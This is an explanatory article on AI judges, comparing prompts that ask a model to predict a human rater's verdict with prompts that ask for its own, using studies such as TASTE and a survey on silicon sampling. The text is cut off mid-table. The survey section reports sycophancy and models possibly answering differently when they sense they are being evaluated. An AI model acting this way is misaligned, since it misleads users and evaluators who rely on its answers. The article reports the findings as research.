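# AI judges: predicting the human verdict or giving their own

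## What an AI judge is asked to decide

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, ranks or approves the output of another model or of a person. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It spread because people are slow and expensive graders. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot writes better answers than the old one may need thousands of comparisons, and a model can make them overnight. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers in medicine, psychology and social science now also use models for labelling that people used to do.

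Judging takes a few standard forms. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, from 1 to 10 in that paper. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing many models in pairs takes a lot of judgments, while single-answer grading can miss a small difference between two good answers. Other judges give a yes or a no. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge decides whether a response commits a particular violation listed in a rubric, the written criteria for the task. A judge that approves actions also makes a yes-or-no decision, either letting an action through or blocking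 it.

Developers use these verdicts to score or rank models in tests and to shape what a model learns in training. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, uses three AI judges to score its benchmark. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how many developers began using AI judges to produce preference data for training (records of which of two answers is better) where they had previously used reward models, which are trained on human choices to give a score. Mistaken verdicts make test results misleading, but they do more damage in training, because the new model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly favors.

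### Three targets

A verdict can be meant to capture the human verdict, the model's own judgment or the item's true quality. The human verdict is the decision that a given person or group makes or would make. The model's own judgment is the assessment it reaches by weighing the item itself. True quality is how good the item is, whatever anyone thinks of it. Asking the model what a named or described human would decide is a predictive question, and asking for its own assessment is an own-judgment question. An own-judgment question is an attempt to reach true quality, which no instruction can extract directly.

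Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot to plan a Monday in a small town. The plan is fluent and well organised, but it sends the tourist to a museum that is closed on Mondays, and it adds costs of 40, 25 and 15 euros to get 90. The rubric starts at 10 points and takes off 5 for an error that spoils the day and 2 for an arithmetic error, so the true score is 3. The human rater, whose verdicts serve as labels, lives in the town. She spots the closed museum but doesn't check the sum, and gives 5. The model finds the arithmetic error but has no information about opening hours, and gives 8.

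Suppose we instead ask the same model to predict the rater's verdict. The correct answer is 5, but a model without information about the closure can't predict that the rater will object to it. If the model also predicts that raters will skip the arithmetic, its best forecast is 10, which is further than its own judgment from both the rater's verdict and the truth. If the rater had never visited the town, the forecast of 10 would have been exactly right, but it would still have been the worst guide to the plan's quality.

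In a pairwise choice without ties, at least two of the three targets must agree, because there are only two possible verdicts. Sometimes the human's verdict matches the model's and the item's real faults go unnoticed. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) includes an example in which the question was who Nikola Tesla was. One answer read, in full, "A great electrical engineer". The other was a long paragraph that called Tesla "she" and credited him with discovering alternating current, which others had produced decades earlier. Every rater preferred the long answer, and so did the judge, a small open model called Mistral-7B. The raters had been instructed to weigh truthfulness and to look things up when unsure. Their choice is still defensible, since a four-word answer isn't much help, but their unanimity is no evidence that they caught the errors.

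A model's own judgment can also change with the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem that involved adding book prices of 100, 90 and 90 dollars. When asked to solve it, GPT-4 answered 280. When asked to judge two wrong answers, 115 and 295, it wrote down the same three prices, added them up to 295 and called that answer correct. Across ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced separately cut them to 3. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the difficulty comes from the method, because a judging prompt can fail to elicit the judgment the same model would reach without seeing the candidate answers.

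### Two published prompts

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to compare chatbots. In their standard prompt, they tell the model to "act as an impartial judge" and choose the assistant that "answers the user's question better". They list factors to consider, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and tell the model not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The prompt calls for the model's own judgment and mentions no human except the user who asked for help.

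Jung and colleagues wrote a very different prompt for Simulated Annotators, their method for estimating how likely people are to agree with a judge. The prompt states that an annotator (a rater) has chosen between two answers, gives examples of that annotator's earlier choices, and instructs the model to "predict the annotator's verdict on the given example". It includes no criteria and no instruction to be objective.

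The two instructions call for opposite treatment of length when a rater reliably favours long answers. A judge following the MT-Bench prompt should disregard length as a source of bias, while one following the Simulated Annotators prompt should consider it because it helps predict the rater's choice.

Many prompts ask both for the model's own verdict and for a prediction of the human one. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reprints the full prompt of AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot test. The prompt opens by describing an assistant that ranks models "by the quality of their answers", then asks which responses people would prefer, returns to quality, and ends by asking for the ranking "that the majority of humans would give". *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, used AlpacaEval's wording for its judge, which therefore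 had to guess what a majority would prefer, but asked its human raters which answer they themselves preferred "based on your aesthetics".

MT-Bench also has a mismatch between what the judge is asked and how it is scored. Zheng and colleagues wanted a stand-in for human raters and tested their judge by how often it agreed with people, but they asked it to give its own verdict rather than to predict the human one. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), it has become the norm to ask a model which of two answers it prefers, as one would ask a human rater.

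### How researchers score a judge

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a rater give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on first-turn answers, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

Percentages need a correction for luck. Two raters who each toss a coin between answers A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond that:

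kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. This means the judge's agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

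The chance term depends on how often each side gives each verdict. If a rater approves 90% of all items and a judge approves 90% at random, both approve 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both refuse 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82% of items with a kappa of zero. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Together, these figures imply chance agreement rates of roughly 56% and 64%.

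Some studies report correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Han and colleagues point out that a judge could correlate perfectly with people while marking every answer too harshly, so they then compute kappa. Of the 54 models they tested as judges of factual answers, 36 passed the correlation test, and 27 of those also passed the kappa test.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a human baseline. *PromptOps* (2026) defines a judge's "human alignment" narrowly, as agreement with human judgments on the task at hand, and recommends comparing it with the agreement between raters where that figure is available. In *EUDAIMONIA* the judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports a kappa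 of 0.82 for its validity judge and 0.87 between its experts.

A judge can beat the human baseline without judging better than a human. Suppose each rater sides with the majority on 90% of pairs, with independent lapses, and the judge sides with it every time. The judge then agrees with a given rater 90% of the time, while two raters agree only 82% of the time. Pooling the ratings into one label favors the judge further, because the judge is scored against a label that smooths out individual lapses, while the humans are scored against each other's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by scoring each human against the rest of the panel. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies all fell below this matched baseline overall.

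### What agreement leaves open

Suppose a model's own view matches a rater's verdict on 85 out of 100 pairs. A judge that gives its own view scores 85%, and so does a second judge that sets its own view aside, tries to predict the rater's verdict and gets 15 pairs wrong. The score doesn't show which question the model answered. To find out, a researcher has to look at items where the model's own view differs from the rater's verdict, or change the question and keep everything else the same.

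Agreement with human verdicts also doesn't show whether the humans were right. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers where one is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer 56.57% of the time, slightly better than chance. The pairs were hard by design and the model is old, so the figure doesn't show how well current judges perform and can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench. But it does show why a judge that matches human preferences well still needs a separate test of correctness.

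Disagreement can also mislead, because the judge may be right and the reference wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, compared an AI judge with a program that matched answers word for word. A human checked 150 of their 2,682 disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3%. That program was a crude reference, but Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with people. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the rater GPT-4's verdict and reasoning. Raters called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have been corrections and others deference, but the figures don't separate the two.

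The choice of target can also change which judge scores highest. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) scored six judges on 120 difficult records of AI systems calling software tools, once against a program's strict check and once against labels that human annotators had corrected. All six agreed more often with the program. GPT-5.4 matched the program's check on 78.7% of the verdicts and the human-corrected labels on 71.2%, because the annotators were more lenient. The two rankings of the judges were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.26.

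Even "the human verdict" is incomplete until we specify which humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, depending on the quality being rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker predicted the rest of their panel well, with a correlation of about 0.62, which suggests that they weren't simply careless, though a consistent panel can still measure the wrong thing. The experts predicted the crowdworkers no better than the judge did. The panels also followed different procedures (the experts rated twice, the second time after seeing their colleagues' first scores), so the cause of the split is unclear. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel was right.

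### When each target is the natural one

For matters of taste, an AI judge should usually try to predict the human verdict. He et al. argue that subjective criteria, such as how concise a code summary is, may not have a single true rating, and they call treating pooled ratings as the right answer the "ground-truth illusion". If several ratings are defensible, there is no separate true quality for the judge to estimate, and "better" has to mean better for somebody. When the judge is asked to predict a verdict, the designer at least has to specify whose verdict it is.

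A person's own permission is a clearer case still. If an AI assistant is about to delete a user's old photographs, what counts is whether this user would agree. The model's opinion that the user ought to agree is beside the point. (A confident forecast isn't consent either, though it can tell the assistant when it had better stop and ask.)

An AI judge should give its own verdict on sums, proofs and whether a computer program runs. If the books in a sum cost 280 dollars in total, that is the correct answer whatever a rater thinks. A judge that predicts the verdict of a rater who can't follow a proof adds that rater's mistakes to its own.

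Most real items involve both facts and taste. The MT-Bench prompt lists accuracy and creativity among the criteria for a single verdict, and Zheng and colleagues concede that their study combines several dimensions of helpfulness into one metric. A designer could instead ask the judge to assess the facts itself and predict how people would rate the tone. Somebody would then have to decide how much a factual slip should count against a pleasant style, which depends largely on what the people who will use the answers care about.

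## Experiments that change only the question

A researcher can compare the two questions by giving one model the same items twice, asking once for its own verdict and once for a particular human's, and checking both sets of answers against what the humans decided. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes this comparison with 19 models judging research proposals. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) makes a similar one on opinion surveys, though neither experiment completely isolates the effect of the question. In *TASTE*, the two questions led to almost the same average score. In the survey study, asking for a prediction brought two of the three models somewhat closer to the human data and didn't help the third.

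### The TASTE benchmark

TASTE, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, measures how well a model can tell which of two research proposals an experienced AI safety researcher preferred. The researchers' verdicts serve as the labels because there is no answer key. The proposals concern risks from AI systems, some of which don't exist yet, and it may take years to learn whether a project was worth doing, if anyone ever does.

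Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 project ideas that human researchers had pitched to Anthropic's four-month fellowship. They had the model infer questions that might have motivated such projects, added some of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a safety protocol when nobody has designed tests for them.

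Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher) and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For every 15 proposals, they spent 90 minutes reading and an hour in discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal.

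Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, barely better than chance. Agreement with researchers from outside the discussion rose to 68% for revised verdicts in which the rater was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues had a model sort the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it's less clear that it should remove a difference in priorities.

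The final benchmark keeps a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and each label is a single researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 labels and another 27, so a model whose choices happened to match those two people's preferences would do well.

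The human baseline of 77% is an estimate, because many pairs combine proposals that different people rated. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person whose rating set the label. They then checked whether the two scores ranked the proposals in the same order as the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes. When they chose those pairs at random, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

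### The two prompts

Baig and colleagues call their predictive prompt "situational" and their own-judgment prompt "neutral". In the situational prompt, they ask the model to represent one specific researcher, "not a generic reviewer", and to predict that person's taste rather than its own by forecasting which proposal the researcher scored higher after the discussion. In the neutral prompt, the model acts as an expert mentor and picks the stronger project "using your own research taste". In both cases, it writes a short paragraph of reasoning and then gives a probability, which the experimenters turn into a choice.

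Both prompts include the rubric that the human raters received, which makes the two questions more similar than their wording suggests. Raters had to penalise ideas that repeat well-known published work, forgive details that are easy to fix (such as the choice of dataset), and ignore how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. A model that gives its "own" verdict under this rubric is applying the raters' stated standards. Raters also had to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", so their task involved a little prediction too.

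The prompts differ in other ways too. The situational prompt includes the raters' backgrounds, how they recorded their scores, and the fact that they judged each idea as though the date were 1 February 2026. The neutral prompt omits these details and adds the role of mentor. If the scores had differed, the date or the role could have been the reason.

The standard situational prompt describes only the researcher's group and includes none of the researcher's past scores, so in practice the model predicts the score a typical member would give.

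### Scores under the two questions

The benchmark's main results use the situational prompt. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 60%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The table shows how four Claude models did under each question, along with the average of all 19 models.

| Accuracy (%) | Predicting, all 92 pairs | Own judgment, all 92 pairs | Predicting, 52 pairs | Own judgment, 52 pairs |
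|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 57 |
| Opus 5 | 51 | 62 | 56 | 62 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Average of 19 models | 52 | 52 | 44 | 46 |

On the full benchmark, nine models scored higher when giving their own judgment, eight when predicting, and two tied. The 52-pair columns leave out every pair containing one of four proposals that each appear ten times. Excluding those pairs lowered the score of Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, from 56% to 40% when predicting and from 62% to 53% when giving its own judgment, while the human estimate fell only from 77% to 70%.

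The differences between the questions are too small to interpret. The standard error of a percentage, which indicates how far it tends to stray by luck, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. Near 50% accuracy, this gives about 5 points for 92 pairs and 7 points for 52. Fable 5's five-point lead for prediction on the smaller set and Opus 5's six-point lead for own judgment each come to about three pairs. Because many pairs share a proposal, they also carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would, and the true uncertainty is larger.

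Opus 5 had the largest gap on the full set, getting about 47 pairs right when predicting and 57 when giving its own view. Both prompts used the same pairs, so only the pairs where exactly one prompt led to the right answer affect the comparison. If there were 20 such pairs, its own view was right on 15 and its prediction on 5, and a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 4% of the time. If there were 40, the split was 25 to 15, which would happen about 15% of the time. Because this is the largest of 19 gaps, even the first case would be weak evidence.

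Equal scores don't mean that the model gave the same verdicts, either. Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right under each question. Those could be the same 55 pairs both times, or the two sets could have as few as 18 pairs in common. If the pairs were the same, the model may have ignored the change of question, but if few were shared, the change altered many verdicts without improving accuracy overall.

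Reasoning may help models more when they predict the human verdict than when they give their own. As Baig and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning that Fable 5 could do, its predictions improved from 48% to 60%. They generally saw less improvement when they asked models for their own judgment. But most models didn't improve reliably under either question, and Fable 5's 12-point gain amounts to only 11 pairs.

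A model that scores low on TASTE fails to match these researchers' verdicts, but it doesn't necessarily have poor research judgment. The researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, and the models didn't. Models can do much better when they are scored on results rather than by raters. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments for a fixed problem and measured how much computation they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempts. The two results are compatible because TasteVal tests experiment design but not the choice of problem.

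### Where the predictions went wrong

The clearest reason Baig and colleagues found for the poor predictions concerns the motivating question. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answer the same question. The human estimate on these pairs is 82%, but Fable 5 got only 31% right when it could see the question. According to the rubric, every proposal answered its question well enough, and raters should judge the idea itself. The models were given this instruction and were predicting people who had followed it. Yet on same-question pairs, 42% of the models' written justifications were based mainly on how well a proposal answered the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs.

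Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, averaged over five leading models, and left their average on the other 74 pairs unchanged. Fable 5 rose from 31% to 47% on the same-question pairs but fell from 69% to 61% on the rest. So the question contains some useful information, but the models give it too much weight when both proposals address the same question.

The order of the proposals also affected the predictions. Swapping them changed the stated probability by an average of 4 points for Fable 5 and 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Some of this is randomness, since Qwen3.7-Max's answer changed by 16 points when it was given the same pair in the same order again. Models whose answers changed more after a swap tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders before scoring them.

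Seeing how the raters scored other proposals improved some predictors but not all. Kimi K3 rose from 59% with the rubric alone to 66% with examples added, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rose from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The justifications suggest why examples can hurt. One model described the researcher it was predicting as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3", noted a dislike of projects built on synthetic data, and compared the new proposals with similar-looking old ones. It concluded that both proposals would probably score near 3, although every pair in the benchmark has a gap of at least two points. The model had found surface patterns in the scores without working out what the researcher cared about.

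The last finding is the most directly relevant to the difference between the two questions. In separate prompts, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which more feasible and which more novel. They checked how closely these ratings followed the models' predictions and the researchers' actual choices.

The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own predictions of the researchers' choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the choices themselves (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51 but hardly at all with their own predictions. Opus 4.8, for example, could tell which proposal was more novel, and the researchers tended to prefer that one, but the model made almost no use of novelty when predicting their choices.

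This looks like projection, meaning that a model attributes its own view to the person it is supposed to predict. Projection would explain why the two questions led to such similar scores. But the models may instead have mistakenly believed that safety researchers choose mainly by importance. The rubric's instruction to consider what would "actually move the needle" would encourage that belief. Separating the two explanations would require a model whose own priorities differ from those it expects the raters to have.

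On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the label, so a correct prediction had to match one person's minority view. A judge with only a good general sense of quality should do worse than chance on these pairs, while one that had captured the individual's taste should do better than chance. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each got nine of the 16 right, which is too close to chance to favor either description.

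### Answering as a respondent or predicting one

Chapala and colleagues studied opinion surveys, where researchers have begun to use language models in place of human respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. A researcher gives a model a short profile of a person, asks a survey question, repeats this for thousands of profiles, and compares the spread of answers with that of a real survey. But models choose the socially approved answer more often than people do, a tendency called social desirability bias.

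The experiment used ten questions on subjects such as gun regulation, refugees and same-sex marriage from the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters. Chapala and colleagues generated 5,441 profiles, as many as there were human respondents, and put the questions to three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. In the baseline, they kept the survey's original wording, for example asking whether "you" favor more government spending on health insurance for people who can't pay. In the other condition, they asked the model to predict how "this respondent" would answer.

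In the baseline, the model already has a person's profile and answers in that person's place, so it isn't purely giving its own judgment. The experiment varies whether the model answers as the person or makes a prediction about them.

To compare the models' answers with the human ones, the study uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution of answers, Q the model's, and M the average of the two, then

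JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all answer options, of P × log₂(P / M). The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If people split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and the model's answers split 80–20, the divergence is about 0.07. A second measure, the desirability gap, records how much further the model leans towards the socially approved answer than people do.

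For four of the ten questions, the rewritten version also included other edits, such as more neutral vocabulary or new labels for the answers. Chapala and colleagues therefore ran an extra version of those four that changed only "you" to "this respondent". The following figures use this narrower change and average over the nine questions that have a socially approved side:

- Llama-3.1-8B started with a divergence of 0.172, which fell by 0.039. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.070 to a fall of 0.007.
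- GPT-4.1-mini started at 0.078 and fell by 0.017, with an interval that includes no change.
- Llama-3.1-70B started at 0.141 and rose by 0.028, also with an interval that includes no change.

The desirability gap shrank reliably for Llama-3.1-8B (by 0.064, from 0.314) and GPT-4.1-mini (by 0.043, from 0.198). For Llama-3.1-70B it grew slightly, though not reliably. This model gave more extreme answers than people even with the original wording. On same-sex marriage, it chose the approved answer less often than human respondents did, so there was no excess of approved answers to correct. The new wording pushed it further towards opposition.

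All three models are now old, and nine questions is a small sample. The results seem stable over time, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. When Chapala and colleagues repeated the full rewording on eight of the questions with the 2024 survey, the questions where it helped and where it failed were largely the same as before. On a different survey in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, the rewording clearly reduced the bias in all three countries on only two of ten questions.

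Providing the full profile had about ten times the effect of switching to "this respondent". With the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini had a divergence of 0.090 over all ten questions with the full profile and 0.265 without one. If judges behave similarly, a designer has more to gain from describing the rater well than from adjusting the exact form of the question.

Even so, matching a population is easier than judging, because an AI judge has to get the verdict on each item right. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people support a policy. A model that labelled all 40 opponents as supporters and 40 of the supporters as opponents would also report 60 supporters. Its divergence from the human data would be zero, but it would be wrong about 80 people. The survey study does not claim to predict individuals.

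### Why the third-person wording might work

Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations for the improvement and say that their design can't separate them. A model may give more approved answers when the context suggests that someone is evaluating it, and a question about another person may remove that impression. The new wording might also reduce sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to want, because the model no longer gives that user its own opinion. (A later section covers third-person wording under user pressure.) Or the model may stop playing a character and start estimating how such people answer, which can draw on different knowledge.

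All of these explanations predict an improvement from the same change of wording, so the improvement is no evidence for one over another. Chapala and colleagues also tested a preamble that promised the model nobody would evaluate or judge its responses and asked for sincerity. If the first explanation is right and a sense of being judged was the problem, the promise should have helped. Instead, for GPT-4.1-mini, the preamble raised the divergence by 0.043 and the desirability gap by 0.065. They suggest, without having tested it, that mentioning judgment may draw attention to it. If so, the first explanation could still be right, but it would be harder to test because it would fit either result.

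The reason the wording helps matters to someone designing a judge because it affects where the wording should help most. If the wording reduces the model's tendency to please the user, it should help most where the judge can infer which answer the user wants. If it helps by drawing on knowledge about people, it should help most where the judge has a lot of information about the raters, and do little for a rater unlike anyone described in the model's training data.

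### How much any rewording matters

Almost any change to a prompt can move a judge's score, even one that keeps the question the same. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, had a model label how relevant search results were. Depending on the prompt, its agreement with human labels ranged from slight (a kappa of 0.20) to substantial (0.64) on the conventional scale. If they had tried only two of those prompts, one asking for a prediction and one not, they could easily have attributed the whole difference to the question.

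*TASTE* has the same problem. Adding the human rubric to the prompt raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%. Both gains are larger than the biggest gap between the two questions.

In the survey study, small edits could reverse the result. On the question about refugees, switching to "this respondent" raised GPT-4.1-mini's divergence by 0.013. When Chapala and colleagues also rephrased the question to be about a policy, the divergence fell by 0.062. They wrote only one version of each condition by hand, so they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the third person from the effect of their particular phrasing.

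### What a clean test would need

A better experiment would use several wordings of each question. Suppose five versions of the own-judgment question lead to accuracies of 52%, 55%, 57%, 60% and 61%, and five versions of the predictive question lead to 54%, 57%, 59%, 62% and 63%. The averages are 57% and 59%, a two-point advantage for prediction. An experimenter who wrote only one version of each might have used the 61% and 54% versions, and would have reported that prediction lowers accuracy by seven points. With five versions, the experimenter can see that the two-point difference is small compared with the nine-point spread within each question, and so may not reflect a real effect.

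The two prompts should also contain the same information. In *TASTE*, only the predictive prompt described the raters. An experimenter could separate the effect of the question from that of the description by asking each question with and without the description, which makes four prompts. The least natural of these would describe the raters and then ask for the model's own verdict. It would show whether knowing about the raters changes a model's verdict even when nobody asks for a prediction. Any role, such as "expert mentor", should appear in all four prompts or in none.

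Models change their answers when given the same item again, so each prompt needs repeated runs, with the candidates in both orders. The experimenter should also keep the amount of reasoning constant, or at least record it, because a predictive prompt might lead a model to reason for longer, and that could improve its verdicts whatever the question was.

The experiment also needs items that show whether the model followed the instruction, such as pairs judged by a rater known to like long answers. Where length should decide this rater's choice, a model that is predicting the rater will depart from its own earlier verdict. If the model gives the same verdicts under both questions, a tie in accuracy shows only that the instruction had no effect. If it changes many verdicts and accuracy still ties, it followed the instruction but predicted the rater poorly. These outcomes call for different remedies,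 and an accuracy score alone can't distinguish them.

It would help to include items with a correct answer that some raters got wrong. On these items, a judge that successfully predicts the raters should agree with them more and be less accurate against the answer key. If both agreement and accuracy rose, the new prompt more likely made the judge more careful in general.

Finally, the test needs many more items. Suppose the two questions lead to different verdicts on 20% of pairs, and one question's verdicts are truly five percentage points more accurate. An experimenter would need about 625 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, or about 940 if the verdicts differ on 30% of pairs. TASTE has 92 pairs, many of which share proposals, and producing each one required strongly confident researchers, a discussion and a filter that discarded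 most of what they produced. A first clean test would take much less work with material that people have already rated in bulk, such as pairs of chatbot answers.

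## Telling the judge which human to predict

A predictive question is incomplete unless it specifies whose verdict the judge should predict. Suppose five customers compare two replies to a complaint. Three prefer reply A, while the other two and the company's lawyer prefer reply B. The correct answer is A if the judge has to predict the majority of customers and B if it has to predict the lawyer. If it has to predict one particular customer, the answer depends on which one. A designer might also want the whole spread of customer opinion, in which case the correct answer is "three to two in favor of A".

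The designer also has to give the judge information to base its prediction on. The prompt can include the instructions the raters followed, a description of the person, examples of the person's past verdicts, or the reasons behind those verdicts. Researchers have tried all four, and so far descriptions have been the least useful for predicting individual verdicts.

### The raters' instructions

The human raters' instructions are the easiest thing to give a judge, because they already exist. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave four models these instructions, word for word, for two tasks that involved rating text a system had generated from data. The best models predicted the average human rating very well, though they judged content better than form (such as fluency). Their ratings also correlated with the human evaluations far more strongly than those of individual human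 judges did. Part of that advantage may come from using an average as the reference, a problem discussed at the end of this section.

Instructions give the judge the raters' criteria but don't show how any particular rater applies them. If the instructions ask for clear and complete answers, one rater may accept a clear answer that leaves something out, while another may not. As with the rubric in *TASTE*, the judge uses someone else's criteria but still gives its own verdict.

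### A description of the person

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether a model could stand in for two experts labelling transcripts of tutoring sessions. The experts assigned each remark by a tutor to one of about 30 categories, such as giving a hint. The researchers built a persona for each expert from that person's PhD thesis. They had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the same 825 remarks with the first expert's persona, with the second's, and with no persona.

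The labels depended more on the model than on the persona. Labels from the same model using different personas agreed at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models using the same persona agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64.

The personas were also too alike. The real experts initially disagreed about 336 of the 825 remarks, or 41%. When GPT-4o played both experts, its two sets of labels differed on only 110, or 13%. So on at least 226 remarks where the experts disagreed, both personas gave the same label, and at least one of them mispredicted its expert. GPT-4o matched the labels the experts agreed on after discussion 40% of the time with one persona and 41% with the other. Because those labels are a consensus, the study doesn't directly show how well each persona predicted its own expert. A thesis may also contain little about how its author would label a tutor's remark.

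Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found a similar lack of variety with demographic descriptions. They had Llama2-13B, now a very old model, label hate speech in 1,120 tweets about Brexit while playing six different people. The original raters were three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. These human raters' agreement was 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. The simulated raters agreed more, with an alpha between 0.58 and 0.81 depending on how much randomness they allowed in the model's output.

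Some simulated raters also resembled real raters from the wrong group. The persona of a male Muslim migrant came closest to two raters from the Western group. In a second dataset, on abuse of chatbots, only two of the eight personas resembled real raters.

Profiles helped much more in the survey experiment by Chapala and colleagues, but a person's background probably predicts their political opinions better than it predicts how they label a tutor's hint.

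### Past verdicts and reasons

A person's own record is more informative. For *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The annotators chose A, B or neutral and made 100 judgments per task, 4,200 in all. They then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The software also recorded their clicks, the order in which they opened the parts of each page, and how long they spent there.

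For each annotator and task, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples and tested the models on the other 60. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which response the person would choose. Testing four models with four kinds of example and four example counts produced 161,280 simulated judgments. The table shows the average share of predictions that matched the annotator's own verdict, and it also includes results for a zero-shot judge, which saw no examples.

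| Contents of each example | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (zero-shot) | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Verdict and interface record | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Verdict, interface record and reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Verdict only | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Verdict and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |

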